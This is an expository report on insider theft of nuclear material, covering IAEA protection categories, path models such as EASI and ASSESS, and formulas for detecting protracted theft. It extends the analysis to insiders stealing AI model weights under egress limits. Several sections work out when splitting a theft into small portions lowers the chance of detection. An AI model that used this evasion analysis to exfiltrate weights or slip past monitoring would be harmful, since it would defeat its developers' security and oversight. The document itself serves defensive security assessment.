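# Abrupt and Protracted Theft by Insiders: The Limits of Timely Detection, from Nuclear Material to AI Model Weights

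## Two ways an insider can steal

Insider theft of nuclear material is the unauthorised removal of plutonium or uranium by someone whose work gives them access to it. Governments have worried about it since the early days of the nuclear industry. Kikuchi (2017), in *Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material*, quotes an early statement in which the US government presumed that managers and staff would follow national policy. It therefore concluded that any attempt at theft inside the country was "most likely to be on a small scale" and the work of one or a few people.

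One or a few insiders can take everything they want in a single act or a little at a time. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites and publishes security guidance for states, calls these abrupt theft and protracted theft. It defines both terms in *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, a 2008 guide revised in 2020 as NSS 8-G (Rev. 1). The distinction matters because alarms and guards work much better against abrupt theft than protracted theft. It also applies to a newer target, the files that make up an advanced AI model.

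### Why kilograms matter

The nuclear materials that most need guarding are plutonium, uranium-235 and uranium-233, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium contains less than one percent uranium-235. Enrichment raises that share, and uranium with 20 percent or more counts as highly enriched.

A nuclear explosive needs kilograms of such material. For its inspections, the IAEA uses a figure called the significant quantity: 8 kilograms of plutonium, 8 of uranium-233, or 25 of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA defines it as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded", and it includes an allowance for material lost in processing. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that it is therefore not the minimum needed to build a bomb, although people often take it for that.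 The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions about the adversary and uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA also used 4 kilograms, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often. Because the agency is short of money, Moore considers any change politically charged.

Guarding every gram as if it were a bomb would cost far too much, so states grade their protection. The IAEA's recommendations sort material into three categories by type and amount, with the strictest protection for Category I. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has copied the table into its export rules as *Appendix M to Part 110*. For material that has not been in a reactor, the thresholds are these:

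| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | under 2 kg, over 500 g | 500 g or less, over 15 g |
| Uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | under 2 kg, over 500 g | 500 g or less, over 15 g |
| Uranium-235, in uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | under 5 kg, over 1 kg | 1 kg or less, over 15 g |
| Uranium-235, in uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% | none | 10 kg or more | under 10 kg, over 1 kg |
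| Uranium-235, in uranium enriched above natural but below 10% | none | none | 10 kg or more |

Quantities below Category III need only what the table's notes call "prudent management practice". Used fuel may drop one category while its radiation exceeds 1 gray per hour at one metre, a dose rate that makes it dangerous to handle. In *Safeguard Categories of SNM* (special nuclear material), the NRC explains that its own three-level scheme grades material by the risk that someone could use it directly in a clandestine explosive, or use it to produce material for one.

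### Physical protection and material accounting

Two systems guard the material. The more visible one is physical protection, which includes fences, locks, badge readers, cameras and guards. It works by detection, delay and response: a sensor or a colleague detects an attempt, barriers slow the adversary down, and a response force arrives before the act is complete. A door that holds for five minutes does little good if the guards need ten. Path models calculate the chance that guards detect and interrupt an adversary in time.

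Physical protection doesn't require anyone to know how much plutonium is in the building. Kikuchi treats this as the important difference between physical protection and the second system, nuclear material accounting and control, which depends on quantities. NSS 25-G, the IAEA's 2015 guide to this second system, calls for each facility to keep an inventory of all its nuclear material, recording the isotopic composition, quantity, type, location, use and movement. Accounting means measuring and recording the material so that a loss shows up as a discrepancy in the books. Staff periodically take a physical inventory and subtract the amount they find from the amount on the books. The result is called the inventory difference.

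Some material comes as items, which are discrete pieces or containers with a unique identity that staff can count and check by eye. Powders and solutions moving through a process are harder to account for, because staff have to measure or estimate them and every measurement carries some error.

Control is the more everyday half of the work. NSS 32-T, a 2019 companion guide from the IAEA, describes it as the administrative and technical measures that keep material from being misused, or from leaving its assigned place without approval or proper accounting. Examples include a written procedure for who may take material out of a vault and when, and a seal that shows tampering.

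The IAEA wants the two systems to complement one another but have separate staff. A malicious insider might work in either department, so accounting personnel should have no access to alarms and other protection devices unless the physical protection department authorises it, and guards should have no access to accounting records unless the accounting department authorises it. The state's regulator also has to define the amount of missing material that the facility should detect and how quickly it should do so. The IAEA wants accounting systems to address both abrupt and protracted theft.

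Against outsiders, guards and barriers are meant to stop the intrusion, and accounting establishes afterwards whether anything is gone and how much. This division is less clear for insiders, who have permission to pass the barriers. Kikuchi argues that background checks and the two-person rule, under which two authorised people watch each other at work, lack "sufficient technical credibility" against insiders. Anyone with access could come under pressure, for instance if terrorists took their family hostage. Kikuchi therefore turns to measurement, which does not depend on trusting a particular colleague, and expects a good accounting system to detect thefts of small amounts.

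That relies heavily on a system with a known weakness. Kikuchi also points out that the IAEA's own accounting guide says physical inventory taking "may not always ensure the timely detection" of a theft, and that the guide does not clearly specify how often a facility should take inventory.

### Who counts as an insider

An insider is a person with authorised access to a site, system, material or information who could misuse it. The IAEA's definition covers anyone in a position to commit or assist a malicious act, whatever their intentions, and the agency reserves "insider adversary" for someone who acts with awareness and intent. Contractors, vendors, first responders and visiting inspectors are all potential insiders. Access can be physical, but it can also be a remote connection to a computer network or possession of sensitive information.

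The IAEA lists three attributes that give insiders an advantage over outsiders:

- Access is permission to be where the material, equipment or information is.
- Authority is the power to carry out operations as part of the job, and sometimes to direct other employees.
- Knowledge covers the facility and its systems, including the protective ones, and runs from slight to expert.

A person needs only one of these to qualify as an insider. A manager at headquarters may rarely visit the plant but still have the authority to order a delivery. An outsider who takes over an employee's computer account gains that employee's access without the knowledge that usually comes with it. Under the IAEA's definitions, this intruder is an external adversary, and the employee may be an "unwitting insider", exploited without knowing it. Whether the account is used by an insider or an intruder makes little difference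 to detection, because the activity appears under an authorised name in both cases.

Insider adversaries also differ in what they are willing to do. A passive insider only supplies information to someone else, while an active one takes part, with or without violence. The IAEA expects active, non-violent insiders to rely on stealth or deceit, and lists abrupt and protracted theft among the acts they may attempt. It says such an insider "might risk being detected but would likely not risk being identified".

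Guards have to win a fight against armed attackers, but the IAEA counts a non-violent insider as neutralised once somebody has identified them. A door alarm that sounds while the person is still in the doorway comes close to doing that by itself. A discrepancy in the accounting records shows that material is missing but not who took it, and the IAEA warns that an insider who is not identified during the act may be difficult to distinguish later from other insiders.

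### Abrupt and protracted theft

In an abrupt theft, an insider takes the whole target, or a significant quantity of material, in a single act. In a protracted theft, the insider repeatedly takes small quantities that add up to a significant one. The IAEA calls these quantities "potentially small" and says they may come from a single location or several. The agency does not tie "significant" to the 8 or 25 kilograms its inspectors use, so a facility has to decide what the word means for the material it holds.

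Abrupt and protracted theft differ in the number of acts. Someone who spends a year preparing and then leaves with everything in one evening has committed an abrupt theft. In practice, protracted thefts do tend to be slow because, according to the IAEA, each removal can stay within the detection limits of both the accounting system and the physical protection system.

Protracted theft has two variants, and the IAEA asks facilities to analyse both. In one, the insider takes each portion off the site straight away. The material then passes the exit searches and radiation detectors many times, but each check has only a small amount to detect. In the other, the insider hides portions on the site and removes them together later. This gives the defender some advantages. While the material is still on the site, a search can recover it, and an inventory check may show that it is missing from its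 assigned place. The insider must also finish with one large removal, which guards and exit detectors are there to stop.

Small removals are also a problem for the category system, which assumes that the amount of material in a place is a fair guide to the harm its theft could do. This holds if the thief steals only once. But four removals of 500 grams of plutonium, each a Category III amount, add up to 2 kilograms, which is Category I. Amounts of 15 grams or less fall below Category III, and a thief taking 15 grams every working day would reach 2 kilograms in 134 removals, or about half a year. The IAEA describes an insider who repeatedly takes low-risk amounts from a Category III process area until the total reaches a higher category. It advises facilities not to disregard this case, and to add protective measures even where each removal alone would pose little risk.

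The goal quantity is the total a thief must obtain for the theft to serve its purpose. The IAEA uses "target quantity" in much the same sense, and says an effective response depends on detecting a protracted theft before the insider has accumulated that amount, on or off the site. The defender cannot know what total a particular thief has in mind, so has to choose one. For plutonium, the official figures already mentioned range from 2 kilograms, where the strictest protection begins, to the 8 kilograms used in international inspections.

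Detection is timely if it comes early enough for a response to stop the theft before it is complete, and late if it comes after material has left. Detection of an abrupt theft is one or the other, but detection of a protracted theft can be both. If a thief needs ten portions to reach the goal quantity and the facility finds out after the third portion is gone, it may never recover those three, but it still has time to keep the thief from reaching the goal.

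Stealing slowly makes each act harder to detect, but it also gives the facility more chances to detect the theft. The IAEA says that facilities may evaluate their defences against protracted theft in much the same manner as against abrupt theft, provided that they also consider the extra difficulties the thief faces. Facilities take inventories and accumulate records while the theft continues, and repeating the same action many times raises the probability that someone detects it. Whether going slowly helps the thief overall depends on the chance of detecting each act and the number of acts. The agency is less sure about the tools for calculating this. It warns that "the concept of a path or timeline may or may not be relevant", because an insider can spread the steps over a long period and take them in an unpredictable order.

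### Model weights as a target

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone who holds them can run the model on suitable computers. RAND, a US research institute, defines them in *Securing AI Model Weights* as "the learnable parameters that encode the core intelligence of an AI". The weights of a large model can take up several terabytes, which will fit on a portable drive. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the model card for *Kimi K3*. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes. Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its Claude models private, refers to "multi-terabyte model weights" in its *Risk Report* (2026).

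Copies of the weights exist in many places because an inference server, a computer that runs a model to answer users' requests, has to hold them. In February 2026 Anthropic offered its main models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as well as directly, so no single company controlled all the servers holding their weights. A thief would want the weights because they contain the result of all the money spent developing the model. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, a RAND researcher, describes them as the culmination of computing power, training data and improvements in algorithms, and cites estimated costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. Those models date from 2023, and Nevo expected costs to keep rising rapidly.

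A theft of weights can also be abrupt or protracted. The goal quantity is the whole file, or enough of it to run the model. Egress limits, which cap how much data may leave a protected system in a given time, make abrupt theft harder and so push a determined thief toward protracted theft. But stealing a copy leaves the original in place, so an inventory will show nothing missing. The companies have not yet dealt with the insider threat. Anthropic stated in February 2026 that its protections for model weights did not extend to "sophisticated insiders", a term it applied to insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. The question is which detection methods still work when a theft is slow, and how many of those remain useful when the thing stolen is a copy.

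## How path models decide whether a theft is stopped in time

A path model needs four inputs: what the adversary has to do, how likely each step is to reveal them, how long each step takes and how quickly the guards arrive. Analysts developed these models mainly to test sites against armed intruders. The models also work fairly well for an insider who takes everything at once, but much less well for one who steals a little at a time.

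### Tasks, delays and the guards' response

The analyst begins by listing the adversary's tasks in order. In TECDOC-1868, a 2019 technical document on security assessment, the IAEA works through a theft from a fictional research site. The theft consists of eight tasks, starting at the perimeter fence and ending when the thief is back outside with the material, and takes 180 seconds. Guards have more time to stop a thief than a saboteur, whose path would end at the target, because the thief still has to leave.

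Defenders have a chance of detection at some tasks. Detection requires both sensing, in which something produces an anomaly such as an alarm, and assessment, in which someone correctly judges that an unauthorised act caused the anomaly. The chance of detection is the probability of sensing multiplied by the probability of correct assessment. If a sensor reacts 90 percent of the time and staff judge 80 percent of its alarms correctly, the chance of detection is 72 percent.

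Walls, locks and distance delay a thief. At each point where the thief might be detected, the analyst adds up the delays still ahead to get the time remaining. The response time runs from the alarm until enough guards are in position to stop the thief. In the fictional theft it is 90 seconds, made up of 30 to receive and assess the alarm and 60 to deploy. Real sites have to measure their response time. *Assessment of Physical Security Modeling and Simulation in the Vulnerability Assessment Process* (Byrum, Pickrell and colleagues, 2025) suggests timing repeated tests and using the 75th percentile, the time that three quarters of the test responses meet or beat.

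Detection is timely if the time remaining is longer than the response time. The last point on the path where this holds is the critical detection point. If the first alarm comes any later, the thief finishes before the guards arrive.

The probability of interruption is the chance that the defenders detect the thief at least once at or before the critical detection point. The easiest way to calculate it is to work out the chance that they miss the thief every time, and subtract that from one:

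P(interruption) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ)

Here p₁ is the chance of detection at the first point, p₂ at the second, and so on up to pₖ at the critical detection point. The formula omits any chance of detection after that point.

### A worked example

Suppose a path has three detection points and the guards need 5 minutes to respond.

| Detection point | Chance of detection | Delay remaining | Timely with a 5-minute response? |
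|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 12 minutes | Yes |
| Second | 0.7 | 6 minutes | Yes |
| Third | 0.9 | 2 minutes | No |

The second point is the critical detection point, and the probability of interruption is 1 − (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.85.

The third sensor is the best of the three, but it adds nothing to this figure because guards responding to it would arrive about three minutes too late. It would be the first to detect the thief in 13.5 percent of attempts, and only 1.5 percent of attempts would go entirely unnoticed. The site would therefore detect 98.5 percent of thefts but stop only 85 percent.

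Replacing the third sensor with a perfect one would leave the probability at 0.85. Adding four minutes of delay after that sensor would raise the probability to 0.985, because all three detection points would then be timely. If the guards took 7 minutes to respond, only the first point would be timely and the probability would drop to 0.5.

In the IAEA's fictional theft, three detection points leave enough time to respond, with detection probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. The response takes 90 seconds, and 108 seconds remain after the third point. The probability of interruption is the chance that at least one of the three detects the theft, which is about 0.97. A fourth point comes too late to count. If the response took longer than the 168 seconds that remain after the first point, the fence, the probability would be zero even if the fence alarm never failed.

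These examples use exact times, but in practice guards are sometimes slow and locks sometimes give way early. To allow for this, the more general formula multiplies, for each detection point, the chance that detection first happens there by the chance that the guards would then arrive in time. The sum of these products is the probability of interruption.

Variation in the guards' response time can greatly change the probability that they interrupt an intruder. In a Sandia training exercise, *Path Analysis* (2011), an intruder at a reactor site needs another 164 seconds to finish after the critical detection point. The guards take 146 seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 44. If the times were fixed and an alarm had a 3 percent chance of never reaching the guards, the probability of interruption would be about 0.78. The exercise's answer is 0.54, because the average margin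 of 18 seconds is small compared with the variation in the guards' response. Cutting the average response to 90 seconds raises the probability to 0.88, and also adding two minutes of delay at the target raises it to 0.99. An extra fence sensor on top of these changes leaves it at 0.99.

For armed attackers, analysts calculate the effectiveness of the whole system by multiplying the probability of interruption by the probability of neutralisation, which is the chance that the guards then win the fight. For a non-violent insider, the IAEA uses the probability of interruption alone.

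### EASI and ASSESS

The best-known path model is EASI, short for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) presented it as a simple method that an analyst could run on a programmable pocket calculator. Bennett worked at Sandia Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory that also did research for the NRC. By 1979 Sandia had produced a version with computer graphics, which the NRC's research office passed on to its safeguards staff with a memo, *Research Information Letter No. 23* (Levine, 1979). Sandia's 2011 exercise used a spreadsheet version of EASI.

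EASI evaluates one path at a time, but even a simple site has many. In an IAEA example, an intruder makes five successive choices, such as which gate or door to use, which combine into 144 paths. If the weakest path has a probability of interruption of 0.4, the target's protection is also 0.4, however strong the other 143 are. SAVI, a later Sandia program, examined every path and listed the ten most vulnerable (Snell and Bingham, 1989, *The Outsider Interruption Algorithm*).

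Analysts also have to guess how the adversary would carry out each task. They usually assume the lowest chance of detection and the shortest delay that any method would give, even if no single method gives both. The imagined adversary is stealthy up to the critical detection point and fast after it. This makes the result pessimistic, so a detailed scenario will typically give the defenders a better score.

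ASSESS, the Analytic System and Software for Evaluating Safeguards and Security, covered insiders as well. According to Byrum and colleagues, it arose from a policy change at the US Department of Energy in 1984 and 1985. The department had been giving its sites fixed security rules, and began asking them to show by analysis that their risk was low. It paid Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, to build software for that analysis. *An Overview of ASSESS* (Al-Ayat, Cousins and Matter, 1989) reports that its developers completed version 1.0 in March 1989.

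The part of ASSESS for outsiders calculates probabilities of interruption, as EASI does. The part for insiders uses a database of methods for defeating each safeguard and the chance of detecting each method. For every type of insider at a site, it finds the thief's best scenario and reports the probability of detecting it. In *Evaluating Safeguards Effectiveness Against Protracted Theft of Special Nuclear Material by Insiders*, Al-Ayat and Sicherman (1991) write that this first version evaluated only the timely detection of abrupt thefts by single, non-violent insiders. They were extending it to protracted theft because a new draft order from the Department of Energy required sites to evaluate that too.

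Insiders received less attention in the next generation of tools. Byrum and colleagues describe ATLAS, a path program the department developed in the early 2000s. It could analyse violent insiders, but it took its detection figures from the old insider part of ASSESS. Some people wanted to build the insider calculations into ATLAS, but the department did not fund the work, partly because it thought a new combat simulation was much more important.

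### Abrupt theft by an insider

A path model still applies to an insider who takes everything in one evening, because the insider has to complete one continuous series of tasks and get out before anyone intervenes. But the figures that go into the model are worse for the defender and harder to estimate.

Insiders can pass many of the early detection points undetected because they have permission to be there. The IAEA illustrates this with sabotage by a violent reactor operator. The operator enters the site and then the control room in the normal way, and the chance of detection at both steps is "none". Stopping the sabotage therefore depends on detecting the final steps, which take 600 seconds.

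The response time is also uncertain, because someone first has to realise that a colleague is acting maliciously. In the example, realising this takes 30 to 60 seconds, and the longest estimate for the whole response is 610 seconds. The IAEA rates the site's effectiveness as high if the detection comes early enough and the response takes 100 seconds, but as none if the response takes 610. It concludes that the site needs better information about its response time, and probably better security as well.

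Some of the barriers still work as checkpoints. Another method in TECDOC-1868 assumes that an insider passes the first few layers of protection on their own authority, where only a search or a detector can reveal what they are carrying. The insider has to force any layers beyond their authorised access, as an outsider would. The method counts every detection at a search as timely, presumably because the insider is standing in front of the guard. This is reasonable for an abrupt theft, because a guard who finds several kilograms of plutonium at the exit has found everything the insider was stealing.

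### Why the timeline fails for slow theft

The thief in the earlier example takes 15 grams of plutonium every working day and reaches 2 kilograms after 134 removals. Each removal takes minutes, and between removals the thief does an ordinary day's work. A path model requires an estimate of how much time remains when someone notices the theft, and that estimate depends on whether the modeled timeline covers one removal or all of them.

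If a path model covers only a single removal, an insider may leave it with no chance to detect the theft in time. Locked doors and long corridors that would delay an intruder do not delay an employee who is allowed through. The time remaining may never exceed the five minutes the guards need to respond, in which case there is no critical detection point and the probability of interruption is zero. If staff confirm an alarm an hour later, the employee may already be back at a desk or have gone home. The model then treats the next day's removal as a new theft and carries nothing over from the day before.

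If the clock covers the whole series of thefts, about half a year remains after the first removal, so a response within five minutes or five days is fast enough. Every detection before the last removal is timely, and the critical detection point moves to the last removal or the one before it. Comparing delay with response time, which is the main idea of a path model, no longer separates useful detection from useless detection, so the analyst can consider only the chance of noticing the thefts at all.

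The same alarm can therefore come far too late to stop the removal of today's 15 grams but very early in the theft of the full 2 kilograms. In NSS 8-G, the IAEA defines interruption as a response that comes "in time to prevent the completion of a malicious act", and the "malicious act" could be either the single removal or the whole theft.

A path model also assumes that each task brings the adversary closer to the goal and that the next one follows directly. An insider's tasks don't have to fit this pattern, which is why the IAEA warns in paragraph 5.12 of NSS 8-G that a path or timeline may not be relevant.

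The agency does not tell analysts to abandon the method, though. In the same paragraph, it asks them to list the actions an insider would need to take, where each would happen, and every protective measure the insider could meet along the way. This list is useful even when nobody can estimate how long the actions would take. Byrum and colleagues also call insider threats "challenging to analyze" but think that some of the methods used for outsiders can still help.

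### Modelling each removal separately

Path models are also useful for analyzing slow thefts. Even a slow thief has to carry something out of a building each time, so an analyst can run the model on each removal to see which searches and detectors it would have to pass, and whether any of them would stop it at the exit. The analyst has to use the chance of detecting 15 grams, which may be much lower than the chance of detecting several kilograms.

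TECDOC-1868 takes this approach to what the IAEA calls a discontinuous attack, in which an insider completes one task, waits for an indefinite time and then performs the next. It assumes that defenders who detect the insider during any task except the last will have ample time to interrupt the attack. Timing therefore matters only for the last task, which the analyst evaluates as an ordinary path before combining the results for all the tasks. This suits a plan that leads up to one decisive act, such as hiding portions on the site and then removing them together. It fits less well when every portion leaves the site immediately, because detecting the fourth removal may prevent the fifth, but three portions have already gone.

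Running the model separately on each removal also leaves out the time between removals, when the thief is back at work and staff take inventories, check records and notice odd behaviour. Snell, Rivers and Shull's *Summary of Analysis Methodology Results of the Nuclear Security Assessment Methodologies* lists a major weakness of path tools: they can represent only what fits into a detection probability, a delay or a response time. An inventory check three weeks after a removal has a real chance of detecting the theft, but the model can't include it because its timeline lasts only a few minutes.

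The single-removal model therefore gives no credit for late detection. If the facility confirms a removal the day after it happens, the model scores this as a failure even when most of the goal quantity is still on site, so it can make a site look weaker than it is.

Path models also leave out ambiguous evidence. The IAEA distinguishes three outcomes for each task in a discontinuous attack: nobody notices anything, someone recognises a malicious act, or someone notices a problem, assumes it is innocent and fixes it. With a single removal, an analyst can reasonably count the third outcome as a miss. Over a long series of removals, it may be the most valuable outcome, because several innocent-looking problems involving the same person are much more suspicious than one. A calculation that treats each removal separately cannot use that pattern.

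A good score can also mislead. Suppose the site in the worked example scored 0.85 against an insider leaving with 2 kilograms of plutonium. That score depends on how likely the site's searches and detectors are to catch 2 kilograms, so it is very little help in predicting whether the site would stop someone leaving with 15 grams.

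## Adding up the chances of detection over many small thefts

An analyst can combine the chances of detection over a protracted theft with the same rule that path models use. The analyst applies it to every removal over weeks or months, and to the inventory checks in between.

### The combined detection formula

A 2014 training module, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Protracted Theft Analysis*, teaches this method. Oak Ridge is a US government laboratory, and it wrote the module for people who assess the security of nuclear sites. They consider three opportunities for detection:

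- The insider takes a portion of material from its authorised place, which the module calls an acquisition. A badge reader or the two-person rule may reveal it.
- Staff take an inventory, or ask for material to use in a process, and find that some is missing or out of place.
- The insider takes material off the site, past radiation detectors, fences and checks of transfer forms.

The overall probability of detection combines all three:

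Pd = 1 − (1 − Pda)ⁿ × (1 − Pd(t))ⁱ × (1 − Pde)ᵐ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pd | Probability of detecting the theft at least once |
| Pda | Probability of detecting one acquisition |
| n | Number of acquisitions |
| Pd(t) | Probability that an inventory check at time t reveals the loss |
| i | Number of balance periods, each of which ends with an inventory check |
| Pde | Probability of detecting one exit with stolen material |
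| m | Number of exits |

As in the path formula, each term is a chance of missing the thief, here raised to a power because the same opportunity recurs.

Before using the formula, the analyst has to specify who the insider is, how many portions they take and how often, where they accumulate the material, and how many times they leave with some of it. Oak Ridge National Laboratory estimates Pda and Pde with the methods for abrupt theft. Pd(t) depends on how much is missing and how accurately staff can measure what remains. The analyst repeats the calculation for each type of insider, location and plan, assuming the insider chooses the best strategy at each layer of protection.

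Using a single value of Pd(t) is a simplification. The module recommends separate estimates for the first inventory and for each later one, because the chance of detection should rise as more material goes missing. The analyst then multiplies the separate chances of a miss instead of raising a single chance to a power.

The formula also does not include response time. It gives the chance of detecting the theft at any point, even at the last exit or at an inventory after everything is gone.

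### Five kilograms in 5, 10 or 20 portions

In the module's exercise, a hypothetical insider steals 5 kilograms by taking one portion a day, in 5 portions of 1,000 grams, 10 of 500 grams or 20 of 250 grams. Trainees have to estimate the probabilities themselves.

Suppose the facility has a 0.05 chance of detecting each acquisition and a 0.1 chance of detecting each exit. Every portion leaves the site separately, so n and m are equal. Staff take one inventory, which has a 0.3 chance of revealing the loss.

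| Portions | Chance of missing every acquisition | Chance of missing every exit | Chance that the inventory misses the loss | Pd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 1,000 g | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 10 of 500 g | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 20 of 250 g | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.97 |

With these numbers, each safeguard is weak by itself, but together they detect 97 percent of thefts carried out in 20 portions, so going slowly makes the thief more likely to be caught.

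Taking longer can also expose the thief to more inventories. If the insider takes one of the 20 portions each week and staff take inventory every month, there will be about four inventories. If each inventory independently has a 0.3 chance of detecting the loss, the chance that all four miss it is 0.24, and Pd rises to 0.99.

An insider who hides the portions on the site and removes them together passes through the exit checks only once, but with the full 5 kilograms. If the checks have a 0.9 chance of detecting that much, Pd is 0.95 for 5 acquisitions and 0.97 for 20. The exit checks provide most of the protection, however many portions the insider took.

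### When smaller portions help the thief

The table above assumes the same 0.1 chance of detecting an exit with 1,000 grams as with 250 grams, but a radiation detector may be much less likely to detect the smaller amount. If so, each smaller removal is safer for the thief, but splitting up the theft lowers the overall chance of detection only if the added safety of each removal outweighs the risk from making more of them.

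Let G be the goal quantity and p(x) the chance of detecting one act that involves an amount x, where an act means taking one portion and leaving with it. It helps to convert this chance into a hazard:

h(x) = −ln(1 − p(x))

For small chances, the hazard is almost the same as the chance itself. Its advantage is that hazards add up. If the thief splits G into n equal portions, the summed hazard is n × h(G/n), and the chance of detecting at least one act is:

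1 − e^(−n × h(G/n))

As a thief splits the theft into more portions, the chance of detection therefore rises or falls with n × h(G/n). The same reasoning applies to anything a thief can take in pieces, including a file of model weights.

With the probabilities in the exercise, the chance of detecting a portion at either the acquisition or the exit is 1 − (0.95 × 0.9) = 0.145. The next table keeps that figure for a 1,000-gram portion and varies the chance of detection for smaller ones. It excludes detection by the inventory.

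| Hazard of one act | 5 portions | 10 portions | 20 portions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every portion size | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Proportional to the amount | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Proportional to the square of the amount | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

Splitting makes no difference if halving the portion halves the hazard, but if halving the portion cuts the hazard to a quarter, the thief gains from every further split. The calculated detection probability for the same 20 removals can therefore be 0.96 or 0.18, depending on an assumption that does not appear in the combined formula.

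Which row is realistic depends on the safeguard. A colleague's chance of noticing someone open the wrong container is about the same whether the person takes 250 grams or 1,000. The same is true of the two-person rule and badge readers, which depend on what a person does and where they go. Scales and radiation detectors measure the material itself, and may have almost no chance of detecting a small enough amount.

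A fixed minimum risk per act, even a low one, limits how far a thief can reduce the overall risk by dividing the theft into smaller portions. Suppose the hazard of each act is a constant 0.01 plus a part proportional to the square of the amount taken. The chance of detection falls from 0.54 for 5 portions to 0.32 for 20, then rises to 0.65 for 100. Raising the constant to 0.04 would increase the lowest possible chance of detection from about 0.32 to about 0.54.

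This is a good reason for a facility to keep some safeguards that don't depend on the amount taken. Performance tests can estimate Pda and Pde for each portion size only if they use small amounts as well as large ones.

### Checks that fail more than once

The combined formula also assumes that a check has the same chance of detecting the thief each time, whatever happened before. This would be reasonable if misses were just bad luck, but a guard who missed something yesterday because of poor search technique will probably miss it again today.

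The developers of ASSESS, the Department of Energy's evaluation software, faced this problem when they extended the program to protracted theft. In 1991, Al-Ayat and Sicherman listed the questions the developers needed to settle. They had to choose the period each calculation should cover and identify the safeguards a thief would encounter more than once, either because the thief repeats an action or because staff repeat a check. They also had to decide whether a safeguard works as well on later occasions as on the first, and how to combine physical protection, material control and accounting. The extension became the Protracted Insider module of ASSESS, and Oak Ridge still used ASSESS screenshots in its training in 2014.

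Sicherman's 1987 paper, *Evaluating Late Detection Capability Against Diverse Insider Adversaries*, had already modeled repeated checks for a different purpose, to estimate how likely a facility is to discover a theft as time passes after it. The analyst lists the activities that might reveal the loss, such as a daily check, a process call every 15 days, a monthly inventory and a yearly audit. As in a path model, an alarm counts as detection only if staff correctly identify its cause.

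For each activity and each type of insider, experts estimate two probabilities. P₁ is the chance that the activity detects the loss the first time, and P₂ is the chance that it detects the loss the second time after missing it the first. P₂ is often lower, since a false record that survived one inventory is likely to survive the next, but it can be higher if the deception gets harder to keep up.

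Experts could not give consistent estimates for the tenth or fiftieth check, so the model extrapolates from these two figures with a Weibull curve. Engineers use this curve for failure rates that change over time. Sicherman's formula can be rearranged to give the chance of detection by the k-th check:

1 − (1 − P₁)^(kᵇ), where b = log₂[1 + ln(1 − P₂) ÷ ln(1 − P₁)]

If P₂ equals P₁, b is 1 and the formula is the usual one for independent checks. If P₂ is lower, b is less than 1 and each new check adds less than the one before.

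Sicherman's example is a daily check with a P₁ of 0.5 and a P₂ of 0.1. If every later check also had a 0.1 chance, detection would be practically certain after 60 days. Practitioners judged this result too optimistic, because a check that got so much worse between the first and second day would probably keep getting worse. If checks after the second were worthless, the total chance of detection would stay at 0.55. The Weibull curve falls between these two cases. It gives the third check a 0.07 chance and the fourth 0.05, and the total reaches about 0.80 after 60 days.

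The model also allows for uncertain timing. A thief may strike just before a monthly inventory or just after one, so after ten days the model counts a third of P₁ for the inventory. It combines different activities by assuming they are independent and multiplying their chances of missing the theft. That assumption is convenient but optimistic if one insider can influence several of the activities.

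In a 2010 doctoral dissertation, Durán approached the same problem differently, drawing on studies of human error in nuclear power plants. An operator checking a valve, like a custodian checking a vault, has to notice when something is wrong. Durán used a handbook by Swain and Guttmann, which estimates that people miss an error 10 percent of the time in routine checks with written materials, and 50 percent of the time when they are the second person to check a colleague's routine work. These estimates are for honest mistakes, and someone trying to hide a theft would presumably be harder to catch.

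The handbook also gives a formula for how one miss affects the next check. After each miss, the chance of detection falls to a fixed fraction of what it was, and the fraction depends on how closely the checks are related. Durán applied this to a check that staff carry out daily for 30 days, while an insider waits for a chance to move stolen material out of a protected area. The insider is equally likely to move it on any of the 30 days, and detection counts only if it comes in time.

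| Dependence between checks | Chance of detection after a miss, relative to the previous check | Timely detection if the first check has a 0.02 chance | Timely detection if the first check has a 0.5 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 0.258 | 0.967 |
| Low | 19/20 | 0.180 | 0.963 |
| Moderate | 6/7 | 0.106 | 0.939 |
| High | 1/2 | 0.038 | 0.699 |
| Complete | 0 | 0.020 | 0.500 |

Dependence matters most for the weak check, the kind that calculations for protracted theft rely on. Repeating it makes it almost 13 times as effective if the checks are independent, but adds nothing if they are completely dependent. Durán and Wyss (2011), in *Human Reliability-Based MC&A Methods for Evaluating the Effectiveness of Protecting Nuclear Material*, expect the chance of detection to decline in most cases where one person keeps repeating a check. Durán's dissertation suggests having a different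 person do the check each time.

Dependence between checks can also help the defender. In Durán's full model, an inventory check that finds something missing puts the facility on alert. Staff start searching, and the thief is less likely to get through the next exit. The combined formula leaves out this effect because each term stays the same whatever the other checks find.

### Safeguards with a blind spot

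A simpler way to represent dependence is to suppose that a safeguard may be blind to a particular insider. The insider might have a job that exempts them from a search, for example. Let q be the probability that the safeguard cannot detect this insider at all, and p its chance of detecting each act if it can. Over n acts, the probability of detection is:

(1 − q) × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

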